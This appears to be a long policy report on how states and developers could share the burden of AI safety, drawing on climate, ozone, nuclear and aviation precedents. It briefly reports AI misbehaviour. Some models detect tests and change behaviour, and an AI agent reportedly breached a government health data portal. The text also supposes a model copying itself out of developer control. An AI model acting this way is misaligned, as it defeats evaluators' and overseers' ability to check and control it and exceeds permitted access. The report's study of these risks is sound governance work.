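Sharing a safety method with a rival can make the rival's systems safer, but it can also make them more capable. As before, q is the share of risk that a fully adopted method removes, and a is the level of adoption. Let p be the rival's risk of causing a catastrophe and k the risk added by any capability the rival gains. Sharing reduces the total risk if

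a × q × p > k

The left side is the risk that wider adoption removes, and the right side is the risk that the spillover adds. Bucknall and colleagues discuss one kind of work that probably meets this condition and another that may not. The hypothetical numbers below show the difference, and the rival starts with a 10% risk in both cases.

- **A standard for reporting AI incidents:** If fully adopted, it would remove 20% of the rival's risk, and the rival adopts it at a level of 0.5. This removes one percentage point of risk. The standard mostly records what both sides already know, so it adds only 0.1 points. Sharing it lowers the risk by 0.9 points.
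- **A technique for drawing out a model's full abilities:** Testers use such techniques to find dangerous capabilities, but developers can use them to improve performance. An early one was simply to tell a model to think step by step. Suppose the technique would remove 10% of the rival's risk if the rival used it fully for safety, and the rival does so at a level of 0.5. This removes 0.5 points, but the extra capability adds two. Sharing it raises the risk by 1.5 points, and even full adoption would remove only one point.

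Adoption isn't guaranteed, as the spread of earlier alignment methods showed, and a rival may use the capability while ignoring the safety benefit. If the leading developer responds to a stronger rival by cutting corners, k should include that extra risk too. But Gan's model of competing developers suggests that publishing all capability research immediately could slow the race, which would make k smaller or even negative.

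A developer can also share a finding selectively. Guest and colleagues suggest that developers could give findings that are too dangerous to publish to people working on safeguards, perhaps through a government safety institute. In the second example, selective sharing would be worthwhile if the institute's tests still removed 0.3 points of risk and leaks added only 0.1. But fewer researchers could then check the finding or build on it, so Guest and colleagues think secrecy will often be the wrong choice.

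### What could rival states share?

States have shared safety technology with rivals before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides wanted to avoid an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The k in the condition above was therefore small.

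They consider four dangers of cooperating on AI: advancing capabilities worldwide, helping a rival catch up, revealing sensitive information, and giving a partner a chance to do deliberate harm. They then look for these dangers in four areas of technical work.

| Area | Example of a danger | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems or data centres) | A partner builds in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in the open and reward people who find flaws |
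| Protocols and standards | States promote rules that favour their own companies | Stick to established knowledge and less sensitive subjects |
| Infrastructure (shared software and computing power) | A partner uses the chips to develop harmful systems | Share general testing software |
| Evaluations | A rival learns how to get more out of its own models | Test for false or biased answers instead of dangerous abilities |

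Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, but they don't advise against cooperating on the other two. They assess the dangers of sharing and leave the benefits for later research. This addresses only one side of the condition, since a standard that is safe to share may still do little good if nobody follows it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends that competitors share several of the same things, including verification methods, risk-management standards and some risk evaluations. It also calls for agreed risk thresholds, shared reporting of serious incidents and common filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data. It excludes sensitive intellectual property, but claims that much of the remaining research can be shared with little or no competitive disadvantage. The Consensus isn't fully independent support for Bucknall's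 conclusions, because it cites his paper and shares several contributors with it, including Bucknall and Yoshua Bengio.

The signatories compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. The comparison works best where customers distrust the whole industry, so that when one company has an accident, the others lose business too. It works less well where a developer sells its product as safer than its rivals', because sharing its safety methods would give away that advantage. A developer therefore has little to lose by sharing a filter for weapons-related material, but good reason to keep to itself a method that makes its agents unusually reliable.

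## Why does climate-style burden-sharing fit AI safety badly?

States that agree to share safety work must still decide who pays and who holds back. Climate agreements are an obvious model, because governments have spent more than three decades dividing the cost of another global public good. Their methods rely on the summation rule, under which cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same good anywhere.

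Negotiators can compare one country's emissions target with another's, and countries can trade cuts. Suppose Germany would have to spend $100 to cut its next tonne of emissions, and Kenya would have to spend $20. If Germany pays Kenya $50 to make the cut instead, Germany saves $50, Kenya gains $30 and the climate is no worse off. Donors also know what their money buys, since at $20 a tonne, $1 million pays for a cut of 50,000 tonnes. In practice, somebody has to check that Kenya would not have made the cut anyway, and that the two countries don't both count it.

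### How climate agreements divide the effort

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) established the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country has a duty to act, but richer countries must do more because they caused more of the problem and can better afford to fix it. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate that Global North countries have used more than three times their share of the emissions the atmosphere can safely take. The poorest tenth of the world's people have produced less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions.

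*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) gives the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 as a major example of a treaty that allows for countries' different levels of development. The protocol set binding targets only for industrialised countries. Under the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* of 2015, every country must submit a pledge and take steps towards it, but each decides how much to promise. Countries renew their pledges every five years, and each new pledge should go further than the last. A country that misses its pledge faces no penalty, because the compliance committee has to be "non-punitive".

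The agreement also obliges developed countries to help developing ones pay for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, but doesn't set an amount. Rich countries had promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, and first reached that amount in 2022. In 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

### Is there a tonne of safety?

One developer's extra month of testing can make up for another's reckless release only if their risks are independent, so that their hazards add up. Hazard would then be the right unit for comparing contributions, but nobody can measure it. A developer that claimed to have removed 0.01 of hazard couldn't prove it, and its rivals would have a strong incentive to dispute the claim.

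Money is easier to count, but a company could meet a spending target by counting reliability work it would have done anyway or by relabelling capability research as safety research.

The most practical candidate is computing power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that caps the amount anyone may use to train an AI system. Finke points out that the cap would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the systems that developers can train below it. A tonne of carbon dioxide will warm the planet about as much in 2035 as in 2025, but a training run of a given size may become much more dangerous. Finke also looks for conditions under which governments could safely relax the cap, and finds that conditions that are easy to verify tend to reflect the risk less accurately, a problem that units of safety share.

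### An equal cut that changes nothing

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, each agree to cut the computing power of their largest training runs by 20%. Any run of 100 units or more carries an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, and smaller runs are harmless. Country C then buys 40 units of A's allowance, as it could with tradable emission permits.

| | Before the agreement | After a 20% cut | After C buys 40 units from A |
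|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 500 | 400 | 360 |
| Country B | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Country C | 90 | 72 | 112 |
| Total | 790 | 632 | 632 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 19% | 19% | 27% |

All three countries have kept their promise, and the total has fallen by a fifth, but A and B are still above the danger level. The trade leaves the total unchanged but allows C to build a dangerous system too. To remove the danger, A would have to cut its largest run by more than 80% and B by more than 50%, while C would only have to stay below 100. If the danger rose gradually with computing power, an equal cut would do some good, but the countries would still need to know how steeply it rose to judge whether the cut was fair or sufficient.

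National pledges also fit AI safety badly. If one country makes a weak climate pledge, other countries' emissions cuts still reduce warming by just as much. But a weak AI safety pledge from a country with a frontier developer could leave everyone exposed. Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so they have little to pledge.

Five years is also a long time between pledges. Finke recommends letting a state leave an AI agreement at four months' notice, in case a country outside it suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months.

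### What climate finance could pay for

Burden-sharing works much better for goods that money from any country can buy. If a shared centre for testing AI systems costs $100 million a year and governments divide the bill in proportion to national income, a country with 25% of the world's income pays $25 million and one with 0.1% pays $100,000. Governments can set these shares without comparing how careful each country's AI developers are.

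Incident monitoring also suits this approach, because each country's reports add to what everyone knows. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report for the World Internet Conference, which uses data from an OECD monitor, documented AI incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting rather than more harm. Where nobody records incidents, a failure can go unnoticed until it happens again somewhere else.

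The Paris Agreement requires countries to report their emissions, and Article 13 promises developing countries continuous support in building the capacity to do so. An AI fund could follow this precedent by paying for regulators who can test a chatbot in local languages or investigate an accident at a hospital. This would help states that can't supervise AI themselves, even if they will never host a frontier developer.

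So far, governments have promised much less for AI than for the climate. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a UN resolution, promoted by China, that calls on states to include AI capacity building in their national policies and cooperate more closely. The resolution does not oblige them to pay. Money also can't quickly create experienced testers, so a new fund might at first only move them between institutes.

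### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Like climate agreements, it uses a common unit. A country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by a number that reflects how much damage the chemical does, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11. The original text (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, UK Treaty Series, 1990) required members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and eventually halve it.

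The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Within a year of its start, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and they were to extend the ban to products containing them. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it fully complied with the limits. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications by members that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

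A simplified example shows why the threshold and the trade bans work well together. Suppose trade in these goods is worth 10 to a country that can trade with the whole world, and giving up CFCs costs it 2. Members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If members make up 20% of the market, the country gets 8 by staying out and nothing by joining, because the cost of giving up CFCs cancels out the 2 it gains from trade. If members make up two thirds, it gets 3.3 by staying out and 4.7 by joining. Above 60%, joining is the better choice even for a country that cares nothing about the ozone layer, and each new member gives the remaining outsiders more reason to join.

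The Paris Agreement also needed at least 55 countries with at least 55% of emissions to take effect, but it does not ban trade with countries outside it. A country therefore loses little by leaving, and the United States has left twice.

The Montreal Protocol also made allowances for poorer countries. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund to help these countries pay for the cuts, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which lists the current articles, includes one on this financial mechanism and another on technology transfer.

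Industry also had a substitute for CFCs to sell. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international project for the most advanced AI, notes that the world switched from CFCs to hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol, which became the first universally ratified UN treaty. Hydrofluorocarbons do not deplete the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the protocol now limits them too.

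### Does AI have an equivalent?

No AI agreement in force combines trade measures with a participation threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the closest proposal, from Robert Trager and others. An international body would certify states that regulate AI properly, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The paper compares this to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the European market. But the Act regulates products rather than countries, so a company could sell a compliant system in Europe and build a dangerous one at home.

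American restrictions on chip exports are a powerful trade measure, but they don't reward safety, because China can't get them lifted by supervising its developers more strictly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty, but only to illustrate what governments might negotiate.

Trade bans would also be harder to enforce for AI than for CFCs. Customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border but not a downloaded model, so a ban would have to focus on chips and paid services. A company that gives up a frontier system also has no equally profitable substitute to sell, unless alignment research provides one.

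### States without a frontier developer

Most countries can do little to prevent an AI catastrophe but would suffer from one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar mismatch between different kinds of people and organisations. In late 2025, they ran a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants in a Delphi study see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds.

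The experts rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. The table gives the usual range of the median ratings across the risks.

| | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public and others affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

The experts also rated the responsibility of governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 to 5 for most risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that the public is also the most vulnerable group in aviation and medicine, where manufacturers and regulators are responsible for safety. Binding standards and liability give them a reason to act there, but such measures are new or missing for AI.

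This supports holding developers and governments responsible, but it doesn't show how to divide the burden between countries. The study puts all governments in one category, whether or not they have a frontier developer to regulate. It also combines three meanings of responsibility: having a duty to act, being able to act and helping to cause the harm. Kenya's government has a duty to protect Kenyans from AI, but little power over a laboratory in California. 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, so the study is weak evidence of what people elsewhere would consider fair.

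The case for keeping equity central is that countries without frontier developers bear risks they had no say in creating, and safety rules may also delay their access to the benefits. Delaying a medical AI system matters more in a district with no doctors than in a city with many. There is also a practical argument that governments that consider the rules unfair may refuse to report incidents, or may welcome developers who want to escape regulation elsewhere.

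These countries also have some influence over the rules. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on what the Global South can do about catastrophic AI risk, cites the climate talks as a precedent, noting that the final Paris Agreement explicitly restated the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

Countries can fairly pay different shares of the cost of AI safety, but rules against the most dangerous projects have to apply equally to all of them, including poorer ones. The Montreal Protocol could safely give developing countries ten extra years because each used so little of the ozone-depleting chemicals. Where AI safety follows the weakest-link rule, however, one exempt country could put everyone at risk.

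### Who should compensate whom?

In climate policy, rich countries pay poorer ones to cut emissions. With AI, most of the restraint would have to come from a few wealthy companies in the United States and China. If everyone who benefited from their restraint had to pay for it, people in poor countries would be paying some of the world's richest companies not to endanger them.

Such payments could also backfire, because a company could start a reckless project to be paid for stopping it. Researchers found evidence that some chemical factories produced more of a waste gas when they could earn credits under the Kyoto Protocol for destroying it. Governments therefore shouldn't pay developers for obeying safety rules.

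The claim is stronger for countries that lose benefits because of the rules. Suppose a country has no frontier developer, and a safety rule spares it expected harm worth 3 but delays medical and farming tools worth 5 to it. The country has good reason to oppose the rule unless others make up the difference of 2. They could do this with money or with cheap access to systems that have already passed their safety tests.

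States that could build frontier systems but agree not to do so also have a claim to compensation. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of international security agreements, finds that these agreements often use such benefits to persuade states to join or stay. *International Agreements on AI Safety* adds that sharing AI technology may also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. The compensation would then cost the leading states less, although it could leave the recipients dependent on their suppliers.

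Compensation for past harm is harder to arrange. International nuclear law makes the operator of a power plant liable for an accident, so victims know whom to claim from. Germany and Austria contested this rule when governments drafted it, and critics object that under it operators can owe more than they can pay, and that it puts efficiency ahead of justice. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that choosing one liable party for AI is close to infeasible, because so many companies contribute to a system and their contributions are hard to trace.

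Governments could avoid some of this difficulty by collecting the money in advance, through a levy on the computing power that frontier developers use for training. Computing power is a poor measure of safety, but the levy only has to charge more to developers likely to create more risk. The revenue could pay for testing, incident monitoring and compensation for countries that lose access, without anyone having to agree on how careful each developer has been.

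## Which institutions suit which parts of AI safety?

Each part of AI safety tends to fail in its own way, so each may need a different kind of institution. A levy on computing power, for example, could pay for testing or research but couldn't make a careless developer hold back. The second column of the table gives the most plausible rule for each part, though nobody has established any for certain.

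| Component | How contributions combine | Likely failure | Remedy | Existing body or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety standards | Weakest-link or weaker-link | A capable developer can't or won't comply | Common minimum, inspection, help for weak performers | EU AI Act; White House Accord |
| Security of model weights | Weakest-link among copies of one model | Thieves take the worst-protected copy | Security rules and audits for everyone who holds a copy | EU AI Act; audits under a proposed treaty |
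| Incident reporting | Mostly summation | Companies and states keep failures quiet | Binding duty to report | EU and Californian law; US-China channel |
| Shared evaluations | Best-shot for methods, summation for testing | Institutes duplicate some tests and neglect others | Pooled funding, published methods | International network of institutes; embedded evaluators |
| Alignment research | Best-shot for discovery, weakest-link for adoption | Too little funding, or secrecy | Pooled funding for several teams, duty to share | AI Safety Project proposed in 2023 |
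| Limits on pace | Summation, with a participation threshold | Each developer waits for the others | Binding limits that start once key parties join | Proposed conditional treaty |
| Scientific assessment | Best-shot for content, threshold for acceptance | Governments distrust the findings | One independent assessment with broad membership | International AI Safety Report |

### Minimum standards

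A minimum standard protects the world only if it covers every developer that could cause a catastrophe. Some developers won't want to comply and others won't know how, so the standard needs both inspection and practical help. Ho and colleagues explain that in civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization monitors whether states adopt good safety rules and helps them do so. States can also close their airspace to flights from places without the organization's certification, which protects them while those places catch up.

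The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for companies that offer their models in Europe. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. But the Act exempts military systems and doesn't cover a model that a company builds and uses only outside Europe.

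The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies and the White House set the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027.

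The Accord doesn't create a common minimum, though. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. If four companies accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe and a fifth accepted 10%, all five could pass their own audits even though the fifth caused most of the danger. The Accord also leaves out some developers. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, and no Chinese developer did either. The six companies did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually become law and bring the Accord much closer to what the weakest-link rule requires.

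### Security of model weights

Suppose a company keeps copies of a model's weights in three data centres, and breaking into them would cost a thief $50 million, $20 million and $2 million. The thief will choose the third, so better security at the other two would not make the weights safer. The minimum is a better measure of protection against theft than against accidents, because thieves look for the weakest point.

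Among companies, the leading developer's security matters most, because a thief who wants the most capable model has to take it from someone who has a copy. Security rules should therefore become stricter as models become more capable, and should cover any cloud provider that holds a copy.

Developers already protect their models' weights for commercial reasons, but not as much as the public would want. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and the world $20 billion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of theft by three percentage points is worth $30 million to the company and $600 million to the world. If it costs $100 million, the company won't buy it unless a rule requires it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty with audits of developers' information security, models and management. Even perfect security only delays others' access to a model's capabilities,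 since other developers may build an equally capable model within months and publish it.

### Incident reporting

A company that reports a failure risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while much of the benefit goes to other companies, which can avoid the same mistake. This is ordinary free riding, and the usual remedy is a legal duty to report, which the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 both impose. Reports don't add up perfectly, because a second report of the same flaw adds little. If four companies find a flaw and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. If only one company has found it, the chance is 50%, so a duty to report matters most for rare failures.

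Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the incident channel between the United States and China is separate from their wider dialogue. The White House announcement gave no start date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

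Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. A warning can therefore fail at several points. If companies notice 80% of incidents and report 80% of those to their government, and the government passes on 80% of those reports, the other government hears about only around 51% of incidents, even with a faster hotline.

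The specialists also suggest different thresholds for notification. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computer systems in either country might be enough to require it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A channel between two countries leaves out other countries. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

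### Knowing what to do with a warning

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect planning a joint response for when prevention fails. Each company has decided which dangerous capabilities would make it strengthen its safeguards, but doesn't know what other companies, cloud providers and governments would do in an emergency. Mengesha considers preparedness a public good because those who keep staff on standby or slow down their work bear the cost, while everyone shares the benefit.

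Other fields set rules for reporting emergencies in advance. The International Health Regulations give countries deadlines for reporting disease outbreaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to negotiate definitions during a crisis. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts. For instance, a cloud provider might plan to shut down the escaped model's servers at once, while the developer planned to keep them running to trace other copies.

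Mengesha suggests that transparency may improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments, and cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on uncertain thresholds. That experiment is poor support for relying on transparency alone, because most players broke their pledges when the threshold was most uncertain. Sharing plans should work well when everyone wants to stay out of each other's way, as in the cloud example. Mengesha also suggests a financial bond that a company would forfeit if it failed to act. The bond is probably more important than sharing plans when a plan requires the company to make a real sacrifice.

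A disclosed plan can also make things worse. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. The registry would collect open, conditional plans like this one, but this plan loosens a commitment instead of preparing a response.

### Shared evaluations

An institute can copy another's test at almost no cost. If ten institutes each spend $10 million developing the same test, $90 million of that could have paid for nine other tests. It makes sense for institutes to develop tests together, but running them still takes staff time for every new system.

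The international network of government AI safety institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guide to best practice. The guide can save smaller institutes a lot of work, but it can't require developers to submit to tests, and China still isn't a member of the network. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing, which is meant to cover testing, might partly make up for China's absence.

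*International Agreements on AI Safety* cites AISI's own view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. It also describes an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that can't answer a test's biology questions probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily able to help either. A low score has become less reassuring, though. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

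Outside evaluators embedded in a company could see systems before release and watch how staff use them, which a test on a finished product can't reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful. Access alone doesn't let evaluators stop a project, or even publish what they find. If every company negotiates its own terms, outsiders can't compare the results. The network's common methods would help with this, but a law or contract would have to settle what happens after a bad result.

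### A CERN for AI safety

In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. Such a project would suit the best-shot part of alignment research.

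The proposal would also reward members without keeping safety findings secret. The project would publish those findings for everyone, while members would jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. The inventions would be a club good that helps pay for the safety findings, which are a public good.

Ho and his co-authors were unsure whether the project would work, because companies might refuse access for fear that somebody would copy their models, and the project might take safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. They suggest dual appointments for company researchers and different levels of access for different work. Researchers can develop many tests through an ordinary paid connection to a model. Studying how a model works internally requires its weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

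Another weakness of the comparison with CERN and ITER is that particle physicists needed one enormous machine, while alignment researchers may do better with several teams that start from different assumptions. A fund for competing teams would provide more variety than one laboratory and might start sooner. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, and a 2024 plan put the start of research operations in 2034. The UK has begun to pool money in this way through the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in 2025 with Canadian, corporate and charitable partners and more than £15 million. That is a tiny fraction of what CERN cost. Neither a fund nor a laboratory can make a reluctant developer adopt its findings.

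### Limits on the pace of development

If the total risk is the sum of the risks from each developer, voluntary restraint will usually be too weak. Binding limits would fix this, but a developer will accept them only if enough of its rivals do too.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would subject AI development above a computing threshold to strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit projects and could pause any found to pose unacceptable risks. Today's network has no power to pause projects. The treaty's potential supporters also disagree on where to set the threshold. The proposals reviewed in the paper range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

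Governments can also slow releases without a treaty. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet and to let the government approve customers one by one. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, calls this a de facto licensing regime and criticises the lack of defined standards for judging whether a model is safe to release. The episode shows that a government can act within days, at least on its own companies. But delaying a release reduces misuse by customers without reducing the danger from systems a company trains and uses internally. Some American politicians want to go further. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, which would also cover internal work.

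A treaty that sets an international limit needs a rule for when it takes effect. Counting countries works poorly, because fifty states without a frontier developer could ratify the treaty without affecting frontier development. Naming the states that must join solves that problem but gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it still hasn't taken effect because several of them haven't ratified it. A better rule might follow the Montreal Protocol and require members to account for a certain share of the activity, such as 80% of the world's advanced computing power. Only a country with more than 20% could then block the treaty by itself.

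### Scientific assessment

One good assessment of AI's risks can serve every government, so duplicating the work would be wasteful. But the assessment helps governments cooperate only if enough of them trust it. The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to be both good and widely trusted. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

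Ho and colleagues see a conflict between these aims. Broad membership makes an assessment more legitimate but can make agreement harder, especially in a field with little settled science. They contrast AI with climate change, where one assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. They suggest that an AI commission copy the climate panel's aim of informing policy without prescribing it. The *International AI Safety Report* works much like this. It gives governments a common account of the evidence but imposes no duties and can't inspect anyone. It also can't keep up with a field in which the leading model changes every few weeks, though shorter updates came out between the first two editions.

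### Problems with matching

Matching an institution to a combining rule works only while that rule holds. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years. A danger that now depends on the leading developer's caution could then depend on the caution of hundreds of developers, and an agreement among three companies would no longer prevent it. Institutions therefore need a way to revise their requirements quickly. Some researchers think computing thresholds need to be revised every couple of months, while one draft treaty provides for a meeting at least once a year.

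Institutions can also change how contributions combine. Several proposals would allow only one international laboratory to build the most powerful systems. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, which gives the world a 90% chance of avoiding one. A single laboratory with the same 2% risk would raise that chance to 98%. If there were also a 10% chance that somebody ran a secret project with a 30% risk, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be about 95%. Safety would depend on the laboratory's care and everyone else's compliance, instead of the care of five developers. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well inspectors can find secret projects and whether people trust the laboratory with so much power.

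Mengesha thinks global agreement is unrealistic for now and recommends starting with national schemes, or agreements between a few partners, that can later connect. How much a small group achieves depends on how contributions combine. If three of five equally risky developers join, they can provide 60% of the possible benefit under summation, and any one of them might make a research discovery that benefits everyone. Under the weakest-link rule, they achieve nothing until the other two join. Starting small is therefore good advice for incident reporting and research, but weaker for minimum standards unless the group can put pressure on outsiders, as happens under the aviation rules.

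Separate institutions for each part may not be practical. Nobody can enforce a limit on development without evaluations and inspections, and shared research is dangerous if members can't keep sensitive findings secure. Combining the parts also allows bargains, such as Ho and colleagues' suggestion to offer access to advanced AI to states that accept safety rules. But when parts are negotiated as a package, a dispute over one can delay easier ones. Disagreement over sharing vaccines and virus samples has kept every country from signing any of WHO's Pandemic Agreement. Governments could avoid this by starting incident reporting and scientific assessment immediately and linking only the parts that need each other.

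Governments will also have to choose before they know which rule applies. Mengesha recommends testing policies against many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Suppose a budget could lower the risk of catastrophe by the following amounts:

| Use of the budget | If safety is mainly best-shot | If safety is mainly weakest-link |
|---|---|---|
| All on research | 10 points | 1 point |
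| All on inspection | 3 points | 6 points |
| Half on each | 6.5 points | 3.5 points |

Research has the higher expected benefit if the chance that safety is mainly best-shot is above about 42%. A government that has little confidence in its estimate of that chance might prefer to split the money, because the worst result is then 3.5 points, compared with one or three points if it funds only one option.
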